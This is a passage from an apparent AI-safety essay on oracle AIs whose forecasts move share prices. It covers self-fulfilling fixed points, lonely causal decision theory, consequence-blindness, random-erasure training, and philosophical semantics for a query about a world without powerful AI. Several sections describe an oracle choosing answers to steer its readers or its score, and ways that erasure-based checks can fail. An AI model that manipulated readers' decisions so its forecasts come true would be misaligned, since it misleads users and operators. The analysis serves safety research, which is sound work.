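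But it isn't clear which impossible world is nearest. It could be one where the program returns 10.5 and both copies forecast 10.5, or one where the copies run the same program on the same input and still disagree. Some philosophers hold that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one. On that view, "if Copy 1's computer had printed 10.5" is about a world with a hardware fault, and the profit stays at 7.8. Kocurek describes a case that counts against this view, in which a program searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "if the program printed 'Contradiction!', arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false. Yet the view makes it true, because a fault could make the program print this, and arithmetic is (we assume) consistent in every possible world. Apparently we sometimes rule out faults when we evaluate such sentences,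 even if that leaves only impossible worlds.

Functional decision theory can't work with Lewis's account, which implies that every choice but the actual one would lead to every result. An agent using the theory needs to know what else would change if the function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general way to calculate this, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the function. The graph is easy to draw for two copies of a program, with one arrow from the program's output to each computer. But nobody knows whether there should be an arrow between models from different companies, and Yudkowsky and Soares call learning such graphs "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

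They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. This helps an oracle that hasn't yet worked out its answer, because it can still treat several outputs as possible, but it is less help to a user who already knows that the program returned 6.

One commenter on *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* wants to use an impossible antecedent as a safeguard. Each oracle would predict what would happen if its own algorithm, and therefore every copy of it, returned nothing. The commenter compares this to simulating a world and changing the result to 7 whenever anything in it calculates the millionth digit of pi. The safeguard would give the right baseline of 6 for two copies of one program, but if the oracles were only similar, the designer would have to decide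 which programs count as running the same algorithm.

### Predictors that ignore their own influence

These difficulties matter less if the oracle never considers its own influence. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection, causal or not, between its prediction and the world it predicts. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has only one correct prediction to make.

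An oracle asked about a world without AI could still choose its answer based on how it would affect real readers. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still pick the answer that will most impress their friends.

They equate consequence-blindness with following "lonely" causal decision theory. Under ordinary causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, so Copy 1 would ignore its link to Copy 2. Under the lonely version, set out in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the agent also ignores its influence on other agents. It starts with a graph of causes and effects, finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, and cuts the last arrow in each path. For a share price forecast, that is the arrow from the forecast to the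 investors' decisions. The investors in the graph still need something to react to, so the agent assumes a fixed probability distribution, or prior, over its own forecasts.

According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the prior can affect the agent's choice only if the agent directly influences a result that other agents also influence. Forecasting meets this condition, since the score depends on both the forecast and a price that investors can move. For company 20, a prior with an average of 6 leads to a forecast of 7.8, and a prior with an average of 10 leads to 10.2. So the oracle has one correct answer only once somebody has chosen the prior. If the developers kept updating the prior to match the oracle's latest forecasts, the forecasts would drift to 10.5.

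The theory also makes an agent less useful. The agent wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking has no effect. And the theory relies on labels that show which parts of the graph are agents. If the graph represents investors as ordinary physical processes, there is no arrow to cut, and the agent is free to manipulate them.

Training on historical data may not select for either property, because the model's forecasts never affected the outcomes in that data. Hubinger and colleagues add that an answer can influence events in so many ways that consequence-blindness is hard to define, let alone select for. Rubi and Johannes hope training will favor models that honestly report their probabilities, because working out how to manipulate the score takes extra calculation. But honesty alone doesn't rule out fixed points.

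Random erasures penalize a model for taking its own readers into account, but they can have the opposite effect when people are reading a copy's forecast. Suppose an erasure hides Copy 1's forecast while investors read Copy 2's. If both copies forecast 7.8, the profit is 8.88 and Copy 1 gets a squared-error penalty of about 1.17. If both forecast 10.5, the profit is 10.5 and there is no penalty. Training on these erasures would favor a model that forecasts fixed points. Some proposals therefore change the training procedure so that an answer's consequences can't affect its score.

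### What the AI-free query gives up

If developers can't make an oracle consequence-blind, they have a reason to ask about a world where no other system could predict or resemble it. A world without powerful AI is one example, but there may be others. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a much simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. If the replacement always forecasts 6 for company 20, the answer is 7.8. With several oracles, developers would have to ask about a world where all of them are replaced. That world would still contain today's companies, laboratories and software. Operators could test the answer by occasionally publishing the simple forecasts instead of the real ones.

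Nobody can use this method to test an answer to the AI-free query. A random draw can hide an answer or swap it for another, but it can't produce a world where powerful AI was never built. Rubi and Johannes note that, as a result, developers can't train an oracle on the outcomes of such questions. The oracle's answer therefore depends on which of the many worlds without AI it considers, and no erasure can show that it picked the wrong one.

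## Nearest possible worlds

David Lewis analysed counterfactuals in terms of the nearest worlds, meaning those most similar to ours. He and Robert Stalnaker developed this approach, known as similarity semantics, from the late 1960s onwards, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) still describes it as standard in philosophy. If it works for the AI-free query, the oracle can describe the nearest world without AI, so nobody has to choose among the many such worlds.

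### Whether there is one nearest world

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, starts from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the antecedent to their beliefs, change whatever else they must to stay consistent, and check whether the consequent now follows. To turn this into a condition for truth, he replaces the revised beliefs with a possible world. A selection function f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a single world, f(A, w):

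"If A, then C" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w).

Stalnaker puts four conditions on the function. It must return a world where A is true. If A is already true at w, it must return w itself. It can return the "absurd world", where everything is true, only if A is impossible. If B is true at the world it returns for A, and A is true at the world it returns for B, the two worlds must be the same. Many functions meet these conditions, and Stalnaker leaves the choice among them to context.

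Lewis doesn't assume that a single world is nearest. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, restates the condition from his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*:

"If A, then C" is non-trivially true exactly when some world where A and C are both true is more similar overall to ours than any world where A is true and C is false.

This is more roundabout than requiring C at all the nearest worlds where A is true, but the simpler rule fails if there are no nearest worlds. Lewis's example is the supposition that a one-inch line were longer than an inch. However small the extra length, a world with half as much extra is nearer. "No powerful AI" has the same problem if capability is a matter of degree, since for every world where the best system falls just short of the cutoff, there is a nearer one where it falls short by less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's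 *Formal Constraints on Similarity*, Stalnaker replies that such tiny differences don't count in most contexts. That restores a nearest world, but it may be full of systems just below the cutoff, whose forecasts would also move share prices.

The two theories also disagree about ties. The standard example, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, concerns the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" sounds no better or worse than "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French." According to *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?*, there seems to be no good reason to think that the world where both are Italian is closer than the world where both are French, or the reverse.

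On Lewis's condition, a tie makes both of Quine's sentences false. It is also false that Bizet would not have been Italian if he and Verdi had been compatriots. Lewis therefore rejects conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" is always true. Stalnaker's theory implies the principle because the function returns one world, and in that world Bizet is either Italian or not.

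Ordinary speech seems to support Stalnaker. People contradict "if Kennedy were alive, America would be out of Vietnam" by saying "if Kennedy were alive, America would still be in Vietnam". Todd, Rabern and Schwarz discuss this in *Illusions of Commutativity* as the main linguistic evidence for the principle: denying "if A, would C" appears to mean the same as asserting "if A, would not C". Lewis has to deny both that Bizet would be Italian and that he would not be, and *Talking about worlds* notes that Lewis conceded this sounds like a contradiction. But the principle also suggests, oddly, that for every coin nobody ever flipped, there is a fact about how it would have landed.

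Stalnaker later replied that ties are a kind of vagueness. Nothing settles which world the function should return for the two composers, just as nothing settles whether a patch on the border between red and orange is red. He used Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation, in which a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable ranking of worlds, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Bizet would have been Italian" is neither true nor false. "Either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not have been" is true, because every acceptable ranking makes one half true, though which half depends on the ranking.

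Suppose a user asks whether OpenAI, founded in 2015, would exist if there were no powerful AI. If worlds where AI research stalled before 2015 are as near as worlds where it stalled afterwards, then "yes" and "no" are both false according to Lewis, and neither true nor false according to Stalnaker. Either way, the oracle has no correct yes-or-no answer, so whether some ranking of the worlds breaks the tie matters more to the user than which philosopher is right.

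### What makes one world nearer than another

In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine argued that judging the nearness of worlds by their similarity gives the wrong results. "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, or at least we can imagine that it is. But a world where Nixon pressed the button and a fault stopped the signal looks much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. If the more similar world is nearer, the sentence is false.

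Lewis replied that counterfactuals depend on a different kind of similarity from the one people have in mind when they say that two things look alike. He proposed starting with counterfactuals whose truth is clear and finding a ranking of worlds that gets them right. In the Nixon example, he assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the button works perfectly, then compared several worlds where Nixon presses it.

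In one possible world, everything happens exactly as it did in ours until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, in violation of our laws of nature. Lewis calls this a small miracle. Nixon presses the button, everything afterwards follows those laws, and there is a war. Fine's sentence is true only if this is the nearest world in which Nixon presses the button.

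A world with no miracle must therefore be further away. If the laws are deterministic, two worlds that always obey them and differ at one time differ at every time, so such a world would differ from ours throughout its past.

A second small miracle could make the signal vanish in the wire and prevent the war. But Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button, his gin bottle would be emptier, and the click would be on tape. A future exactly like ours would require removing all these traces. That would take a big miracle, made up of many small ones in different places and of different kinds, since removing a fingerprint is a different process from restoring a magnetic tape.

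Lewis concluded that the ranking must have these priorities, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of our laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local and simple violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters people care about a great deal.

The war world counts as nearest because it shares our whole past and needs only one small miracle. A second miracle that prevented the war would add only approximate similarity, which counts for little. Some philosophers object to any miracle and would change the past instead, while people who work with causal models replace miracles with interventions (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022, *Backtracking Counterfactuals*).

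### A small miracle is enough to hide an answer

Suppose the oracle forecast a profit of 6 for company 20, the random draw selected the forecast for publication, and investors read it. What would the profit have been if nobody had read it? The least disruptive way to imagine this is to change the result of the draw. If the device uses a genuinely random physical process, a different result requires no miracle. If it is an ordinary computer program, the only miracle required is one flipped bit. The imagined world matches ours exactly until that moment and follows our laws of nature afterwards.

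The alternatives all do worse on Lewis's ranking. Having every investor independently forget to open the page would take many miracles in many places. Erasing every memory and record of the forecast after investors had read it would take a big miracle, like the removal of Nixon's traces. A world where nobody built the oracle diverges from ours years earlier and so shares less of its past.

There may still be ties, since flipping any one of several bits could have the same result. They are harmless because the forecast stays hidden and the profit is 6 in every case. E(F|E) is also 6, so the nearest world gives the same answer as the average over real erasures.

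A complication arises if chance affects the profit after the draw. Lewis says he doesn't know whether approximate similarity should have little weight or none, because different examples support different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on a coin toss, the coin lands heads, and somebody tells you that you would have won if you had bet on heads. This seems true, but it assumes that the coin would have landed the same way in a history that diverged from ours before the toss.

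Suppose company 20 makes 6.5 without readers in a normal quarter and 1.5 if its factory burns down, which has a 10% chance of happening whether or not anyone reads the forecast. The expected profit without readers is still 6. Suppose people read the forecast and the factory burned down. If we keep the fire, as in Morgenbesser's example, the profit without readers would have been 1.5, but if we instead give the fire a new 10% chance, the expected profit is 6. This ambiguity only affects questions people ask after the fire. Beforehand, it is uncertain whether there will be a fire, and the average of the answers that keep the actual outcome is also 6 (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 1.5).

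### When AI would have had to stop

The antecedent of the unread-answer query is about one answer at one time, but "if there were no powerful AI" has no date. Lewis noticed that undated antecedents cause trouble for simpler theories, such as one that keeps the past fixed up to the time of the antecedent and then applies the laws of nature. That theory can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", but he thought a similarity ranking could. For the AI-free query, the ranking would have to determine when the imagined history diverges from ours.

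One possibility is that the world without AI diverges from ours just before the user asks her question. This preserves almost all of the actual past, but every copy of every powerful system has to vanish from thousands of machines at once. The data centers, companies, saved conversations and puzzled users would remain, and a researcher in that world would probably be writing about the disappearance. Removing these traces too would take an even bigger miracle.

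A similar problem arises with the sentence "If the German army had reached Moscow on 15 August 1941", which Schwarz, in *Unspecific antecedents*, takes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. That morning the Germans were far from the city. Quantum mechanics gives them a tiny chance of suddenly appearing on its outskirts, so the break could come very late without violating the laws of nature. But nobody who says the sentence means that the soldiers would have been baffled about how they got there. Schwarz concludes that the lateness of a break has to be weighed against its smoothness.

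The smoother options for AI lie further back. The table compares four possible breaks.

| Break | What has to change | The world at the time of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the question | Every copy of every powerful system vanishes | Idle data centers and puzzled users |
| 2017 | Nobody finds the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or anything as good | OpenAI and DeepMind were founded, and some of their staff worked on AI safety |
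| 2012 | Neural networks don't have their breakthrough in image recognition | OpenAI probably never existed, and AI safety is a concern of very few people |
| 1950s | AI never becomes a field of research | Most of today's researchers were never born |

The last row follows from Lewis's point that small differences sooner or later lead to bigger ones. Seventy years is long enough for them to change who met whom, and therefore who was born.

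Lewis's first priority rules out a break just before the question, because that would take a big miracle. His second priority favors the latest break that doesn't take a big miracle. To apply these rules, we need to know how many small miracles make a big one. A single change in 2017 might stop the researchers at Google who published the transformer, but other people were working on similar problems and had decent odds of finding something like it, so stopping each of them would take another miracle. An earlier break needs fewer miracles, because the effects of one small change have more time to spread.

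Suppose, to use invented numbers, that keeping the present free of powerful AI takes one small miracle if the world breaks away from ours in the 1950s, five if it breaks away in 2012 and fifty if it breaks away in 2017. If fifty scattered miracles don't amount to a big one, the nearest world breaks away in 2017. If fifty do but five don't, it breaks away in 2012. If even five do, it breaks away in the 1950s. Lewis describes a big miracle as a "multitude" of little ones, "spread out and diverse", but he doesn't say how many make a multitude. The number didn't matter in his Nixon example, because one miracle was clearly small and removing every trace was clearly big.

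A worse problem with the ranking is that AI could have failed to exist for reasons unrelated to AI research. Suppose that in 2020 a few extra neurons fire in some leader's brain, and the leader starts a nuclear war that destroys the laboratories and the chip factories. This takes one small miracle, and the world matches ours exactly for three years longer than one that diverges in 2017. The destruction of most of civilization counts for little or nothing, since it affects only approximate similarity. So on Lewis's ranking, this world is nearer than any of the last three in the table. If a user asked what human researchers would have discovered without AI, the oracle would describe a world where most of those researchers had died.

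Lewis could answer that the question needs a different ranking. He says that his priorities describe only the standard way of understanding counterfactuals, and that context can change it. One of his examples, also from Quine, is Julius Caesar commanding the troops in Korea. Depending on the context, it can be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. In the same way, someone discussing what researchers could achieve without AI would exclude nuclear wars. But that still leaves 2012 and 2017, and Lewis's method doesn't help with these, because he based his priorities on counterfactuals that people already agree on, and people don't agree on what today's world would be like without AI.

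Perhaps the antecedent covers all the realistic dates. Schwarz gives the example "If I had gone for a run today, I would feel less tired", said by someone who usually runs in the morning or the early afternoon. It seems to imply that a run at either time would have helped, but nothing about a run at 3 a.m. Similarly, "if there were no powerful AI, this problem would still be unsolved" might mean that it would be unsolved whether AI research had stalled in 2012 or in 2017. Some claims are true whichever year AI research had stalled, such as the claim that nobody would be asking a language model to write their emails. Most claims about the state of AI safety research aren't, because that research depends heavily on which systems there are to study.

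Schwarz also shows that this reading is hard to combine with a single break. If the sentence about running covers both 7 a.m. and 2 p.m., the break has to come before 7 a.m., so the afternoon run follows a morning that might have differed from the real one, perhaps in a way that made the runner more tired. Then even if each run would have helped, judged from just before it, it might not follow that a run at one time or the other would have helped, although it should. For AI research, the possible breaks are years or decades apart instead of seven hours, so far more could have gone differently in between.

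### What probabilities can and can't fix

Even with an agreed break, the laws may not determine what happens next. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek argues that this makes nearly every ordinary counterfactual false. Take a coin that nobody will ever toss. He thinks "If somebody tossed it, it would land heads" is false, because a toss is a matter of chance and there is no particular way it would turn out.

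It doesn't help if heads is almost certain. Suppose the chance of tails is one in a million and we ignore chances that small. By this rule, if we tossed the coin 100 million times, each toss would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of all heads is 0.999999^100,000,000, or about 3.7 × 10^−44, so by the same rule they would not all land heads. Hájek blames the rule, and he can construct the same contradiction for any other cutoff below certainty.

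According to quantum mechanics, almost everything involves some chance, including a minute chance that a person who jumps will not come down. On this argument, "if I were to jump, I would come down" is therefore false. Hájek thinks people are still right to say such things. Others resist the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Lewis holds that people set aside such remote possibilities in ordinary conversation.

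An oracle can avoid the dispute by reporting probabilities. "If nobody read the forecast, the share price would be $40" is false if Hájek is right. "If nobody read the forecast, there would be a 70% chance of a price above $40" can be true, since he accepts that the imagined circumstances can settle the chance of an outcome even when they don't settle the outcome. *Contra counterfactism* argues against the view that there is an exact number of heads that 1,000 imaginary tosses would produce. An oracle doesn't need that number, because it can report that the expected number for a fair coin is 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. Proper scoring rules reward this kind of answer.

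But to report a probability, the oracle has to know what time to calculate it from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which a counterfactual is about the chance of its consequent, given its antecedent, shortly before it was settled that the antecedent was false. For a hidden answer, that time is just before the draw. For the absence of powerful AI, there was no such moment, because the chance that the world would have no powerful AI today presumably shrank over decades. We could choose the time when that chance was highest, but that might be before anybody had built a computer.

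The choice can make a large difference. Suppose that in 2010 there was a 15% chance that neural networks would never take off and that there would be no powerful AI today as a result. There was another 5% chance that they would take off but stall after 2017, with the same result. Suppose also that human researchers would have solved a certain problem in AI safety by now with a 20% chance in the first kind of history, where they had little to study, and a 60% chance in the second. Judged from 2010, the probability that they would have solved it, given no powerful AI, is

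(0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6) / 0.20 = 0.30

Neural networks had already taken off by 2016, so a calculation from that year allows only the later stall and gives a probability of 60%. Both calculations use the same chances and the same facts about researchers.

The oracle could average the two results, but it would need to know how much weight to give each year. A coin's shape and past tosses are evidence about its chance of heads, but no observation could show that 2010 is the right starting year and 2016 the wrong one, because they come from different readings of the question. The average would therefore be a precise number that depends on arbitrary weights.

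Probabilities also can't settle what the antecedent means. Hájek has a second argument against ordinary counterfactuals, based on imprecision. Schwarz illustrates this kind of objection with Bob, whose medication reacts badly with alcohol. "If Bob had wine, he would have a severe reaction" sounds true until somebody mentions non-alcoholic wine. "No powerful AI" is even less precise because it has no natural cutoff, and the chance that researchers would have solved the problem may depend on the cutoff.

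Under supervaluation, the oracle can still report whatever is true on all the acceptable readings. If 2010 and 2016 were the only acceptable starting points, it could report that the chance is at least 30%. But each further starting point or cutoff can widen the range, and a starting point in the 1950s might bring the lower end close to zero. The user can narrow the range by naming a year, but she also has to say how AI came not to exist. A world where nobody found the transformer after 2017 and a world where a war destroyed the laboratories that year have the same date but very different researchers.

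## Reasoning back to causes: how AI came not to exist

A user who doesn't want to choose whether a failed idea or a war prevented AI could leave the choice to the oracle. It would suppose that there is no powerful AI today, keep everything it knows about how technology develops, and work out what must have happened earlier. Philosophers call this backtracking, and it avoids Lewis's small miracles but requires a different past.

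### Changing the laws or changing the past

If the world is deterministic, its past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, asks what would have been different if you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence. Under determinism, the distant past and the laws together imply that you didn't, so if you had, either the past would have been different or something would have broken the laws. This conflicts with the natural answer that the distant past and the laws would both have been the same.

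Lewis held the past fixed and allowed a law of nature to be broken. He discusses the philosopher P. B. Downing's argument about two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarreled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help. Lewis thought that we normally reject the second line of reasoning because we treat the future as depending on the present and the past as independent of it. He designed his ranking of worlds to explain that asymmetry, but he allowed such reasoning, called backtracking, in special contexts, which speakers often mark with words like "would have to have been".

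Dorr agrees that Jim's case needs a special context, but thinks that the laws should stay fixed even in ordinary contexts. Suppose Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if there had been a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have broken the law, and Frank would have spent his career defending a false one. Dorr has to invent Lavinia to make a changed past sound equally absurd. Her life's work is the claim that the universe's first million years, together with the law, rule out a glass of water on her lectern.

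Lewis's account also gives bad advice when combined with causal decision theory. Suppose Alice wants only to say something true and is almost certain of a deterministic law. She also believes the past would be the same whatever she said. If she would speak truly by affirming the law, then denying it would require a miracle, so her denial would be true as well. Denial is therefore at least as likely to be true as affirmation, and slightly more likely if she has any doubt about the law. So under causal decision theory, she should deny a law she believes.

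Lewis objected that small differences grow, so a lawful world with a different present would have a very different past. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, a world that starts close enough to ours stays close for as long as we like. A difference of a few particles can remain invisible for billions of years and then determine, within seconds, whether a neuron fires. The philosopher Barry Loewer, who also argues that the past would have been different, starts from statistical physics. He holds the large-scale state of the world fixed at the time of a decision and lets the microscopic details vary.

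The unread-answer query has the same result whether Lewis or Dorr is right. On Lewis's account, a miracle flips a bit in the random device, while on Dorr's, some particles were in different places long ago, so the bit flips lawfully. Investors remember the same history either way, and company 20 makes a profit of 6.

The AI-free query is more like another of Dorr's examples. Suppose the President and everyone in the line of succession spent yesterday afternoon in Washington. It sounds true that if a big comet had struck the city then, the country would have no President. But every big comet is so far away that, to hit Washington yesterday, it would have had to leave its actual path weeks or years ago. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and the President would have left. Dorr thinks we could accept this consequence and call the original claim false. We could also keep the Earth's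 history fixed by supposing that freak movements of air molecules bent the comet's light away from every telescope.

A world without AI also needs an early change, but it is harder to say what should stay fixed. Unlike a comet, which is clearly separate from the Earth until it hits, AI has no clear boundary with the rest of the economy. Someone therefore has to decide whether that world still has today's data centers, chip prices and AI safety researchers.

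The philosopher James Woodward thinks the two kinds of counterfactual serve different purposes and have different truth conditions. In a passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, he recommends backtracking for working out how the past would have had to differ, as in diagnosis. He would use a counterfactual that doesn't backtrack to find out whether one thing causes another. Backtracking therefore suits a historian asking how AI might never have been developed, but not an economist measuring AI's effect on wages.

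Confusing these purposes produces strange results. Halpern and Pass define causation in a way that works with either kind of counterfactual. Roughly, A caused B if both happened and, with some other true fact held fixed, B would not have happened without A. Suppose we backtrack from the absence of AI to a war that killed most researchers. By this definition, the existence of AI is a cause of those researchers being alive today.

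In *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, Holguín and Teitel argue that philosophers on all sides of the debate over miracles ignore how much counterfactuals depend on context. If Holguín and Teitel are right, the oracle needs information about what the user wants the answer for. It can't settle the AI-free query by finding the one correct theory of counterfactuals. Someone who asks for the research that people would have produced without AI wants to see the effects of AI's absence, but she also needs a believable history behind that absence. Otherwise, the researchers in the scenario will be as puzzled by it as everyone else.

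### An input that the question doesn't supply

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give backtracking an exact form. They use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that fixes each variable from its causes and from background conditions. Their example has three variables:

X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = X + Y + U_Z

The U terms are the background conditions. Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Then U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

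One method is an intervention, which replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3 and leaves the other equations and all background conditions unchanged. X is still 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

Backtracking keeps all three equations. X and U_Y must therefore add up to 3 instead of 2, so at least one background condition has to change. The table shows three ways to reach that sum. Asterisks mark values in the imagined world, and U_Z stays at −1.

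| What changes | X* | U_Y* | Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only U_X, and X with it | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

There are infinitely many others. To choose among them or average over them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add what they call a backtracking conditional, P_B(U\*|U). For any actual background conditions U, it gives the probability of each set of imagined conditions U\*. They then calculate the answer in three steps:

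1. Combine P_B with the ordinary probabilities of U, and keep only the pairs of worlds where the actual one fits the observations and the imagined one fits the antecedent.
2. Add up the probabilities over the actual worlds, which leaves a probability for each set of imagined conditions.
3. Put those conditions into the unchanged equations to get the probabilities of the possible answers.

Suppose P_B spreads each imagined condition around its actual value in a normal distribution, with variance σ_X² for U_X and σ_Y² for U_Y. Let r be σ_X²/σ_Y², which measures how freely U_X can move compared with U_Y. The expected value of Z* is then

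3 + r/(1 + r)

If both move equally freely, r is 1 and the answer is 3.5. If r is 4, the answer is 3.8, and if r is 1/4, it is 3.2. The equations and observations are the same in all three cases.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest some reasonable requirements for P_B. The actual conditions should be the most probable ones, the probability of moving from one world to another should be the same in both directions, and each imagined condition should depend only on its actual counterpart. But these normal distributions meet all three whatever their variances, so every answer between 3 and 4 is still possible. A more extreme option is to ignore what actually happened and give the imagined conditions their ordinary probabilities. If those are normal distributions around zero with equal variances, the expected value of Z* is 4.5.

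More data on X, Y and Z can help to establish the equations and how often each background condition occurs, but it can't determine how far U_X should be free to move in an imagined world. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat this as a design choice that depends on the purpose. The phrase "if Y had been 3" doesn't specify P_B, so a backtracking question has a definite answer only after somebody has chosen P_B.

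Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention. Suppose two variables, X and Y, always have the same value. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both. For any given P_B, the backtracking answers are identical in all three cases. Backtracking could therefore suit an oracle that has learned what tends to go together but not what causes what. But the user couldn't learn from its answers whether AI had caused anything.

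### When people backtrack

If people all backtracked in the same way, the oracle could copy them. Psychologists have tested this with a puzzle about a firing squad, in which a captain gives an order, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Either shot would have killed him, and the riflemen always obey. People are asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one of the riflemen had not shot. If we imagine that his rifle jammed, the other man would still have shot and the prisoner would have died. But if we reason back to the captain, we conclude that he gave no order, so neither man shot and the prisoner lived.

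The early results conflicted. *Back on track*, by Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, describes a 2005 study by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado in which A causes B and C, and each of these causes D. Asked what would have happened without B, 80% of participants said that D would still have occurred, and 79% said that A would still have occurred. So most people didn't backtrack from B's absence to A's. But in 2010 Lance Rips found that people's backtracking judgments depended on how common the causes were, how they combined and whether they always worked. In later experiments with Brian Edwards, people backtracked less if a component had "failed" than if it had "not operated", presumably because "failed" suggests a fault in the component itself.

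Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions mattered. They first repeated Rips and Edwards's experiment with 40 people, who could answer in any order and tended to start with the cause. For one device, which had the firing squad's structure but needed both middle components to work, 24 people backtracked and 8 answered as if somebody had intervened. The researchers then assigned 320 people to a fixed order. Of the 160 who had to consider the cause first, 36 backtracked throughout and 42 answered as if somebody had intervened. Among the 160 who considered the final effect first, those numbers were 15 and 68.

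That is a large shift for a change unrelated to the device. About half of the participants in each group (82 and 77) gave a set of answers that fits neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people work through a system one part at a time and don't check the whole for consistency.

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues reanalyzed these data in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*. In their best-fitting model, people always backtrack, and they carry each earlier answer forward about two-thirds of the time. Someone who has already said that the prisoner would still be dead needs an order from the captain to explain the death, so she concludes that the rifleman ignored the order. She has still reasoned back to a cause, but one the experimenters didn't ask about.

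People also seem to differ from both philosophers in how much of the actual world they keep. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, use a simple version of P_B with one number, called stability. Each background condition keeps its actual value with that probability, and otherwise chance decides it afresh. In their example, somebody cooks bacon, air currents carry the smoke to an alarm, and the alarm goes off. Bacon and suitable air currents each have a 90% chance on any given day. With a stability of 0.5, each has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 in the imagined world. If the alarm had been silent, the probability that somebody was cooking bacon is

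(0.95 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.487

If somebody had disabled the alarm, its silence would be no evidence about the bacon, and the probability would stay at 0.95.

A stability of 0.53 fitted Lucas and Kemp's experiments best, while the best model in Navarre and colleagues' reanalysis has a stability just below 1. The tasks and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give the oracle no standard human value to copy. The effect of question order could also cause a problem in practice, because a user who has just asked how the world might have ended up without AI may be imagining a different world from a user who starts by asking what researchers would have achieved.

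### Four histories without AI

Powerful AI needed fast chips, governments that allowed it, enough peace to build it and a research idea that worked. Backtracking can remove any of these.

If fast chips had never become cheap, researchers might understand neural networks well but could train only small ones. Safety researchers would have plenty of theory but few systems to test it on. Climate scientists and engineers would also have slower computers, so some differences between that world and ours would not be due to the absence of AI.

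A ban leaves the chips and the ideas in place. But governments probably wouldn't ban a profitable technology unless something had frightened them, so a world with a ban probably takes the dangers of AI seriously. It might have more safety researchers than ours, with public funding, and it might also have secret laboratories.

A war that stopped AI would have killed many researchers or put them to work on weapons. If AI didn't exist because a research idea had failed, the researchers would be alive and free to work on whatever they liked. But most of them would think human-level AI was remote, and few would have a reason to study its safety.

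Backtracking may also change several causes a little. Chips could be slightly more expensive, laws could be slightly stricter and ideas could arrive slightly later, as in the row of the table where both conditions change. If P_B makes small changes more likely, this could be the most probable history. Like the nearest world in similarity semantics, it might contain many AI systems just below the user's cutoff.

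History provides some evidence about which of these was likely. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite the philosopher Julian Reiss, who thinks that historians do backtrack, and that they should consider only conditions that "were likely". One can study how close governments came to a ban, or how many research groups were working on similar ideas. But likelihood is only part of P_B. One of the formulas that von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest makes P_B proportional to

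P(U\*)^α × e^(−βd)

Here P(U\*) is how likely the imagined conditions were, d is their distance from the actual ones, and α and β are the weights given to likelihood and distance. If a chip shortage was more likely than a failed idea but would have changed more of the world, α and β determine which history gets the higher probability. Historical evidence can improve the estimate of P(U\*), but whoever is asking has to supply the weights.

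### America without railroads

Economic historians have already tried to estimate what would have happened without a major technology. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel asked how much smaller the US economy would have been in 1890 without railroads. He estimated the extra cost of moving farm products by boat and wagon instead of by train, including the cost of slower delivery. Many historians had considered railroads indispensable, but the extra cost came to only about 2.7% of national output, or roughly $320 million in an economy of $12 billion.

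The method tends to overstate the loss because it assumes that farmers would have shipped the same goods along the same routes, when they could have grown crops closer to water. Fogel also argued that about 5,000 miles of new canals would have reduced the loss further.

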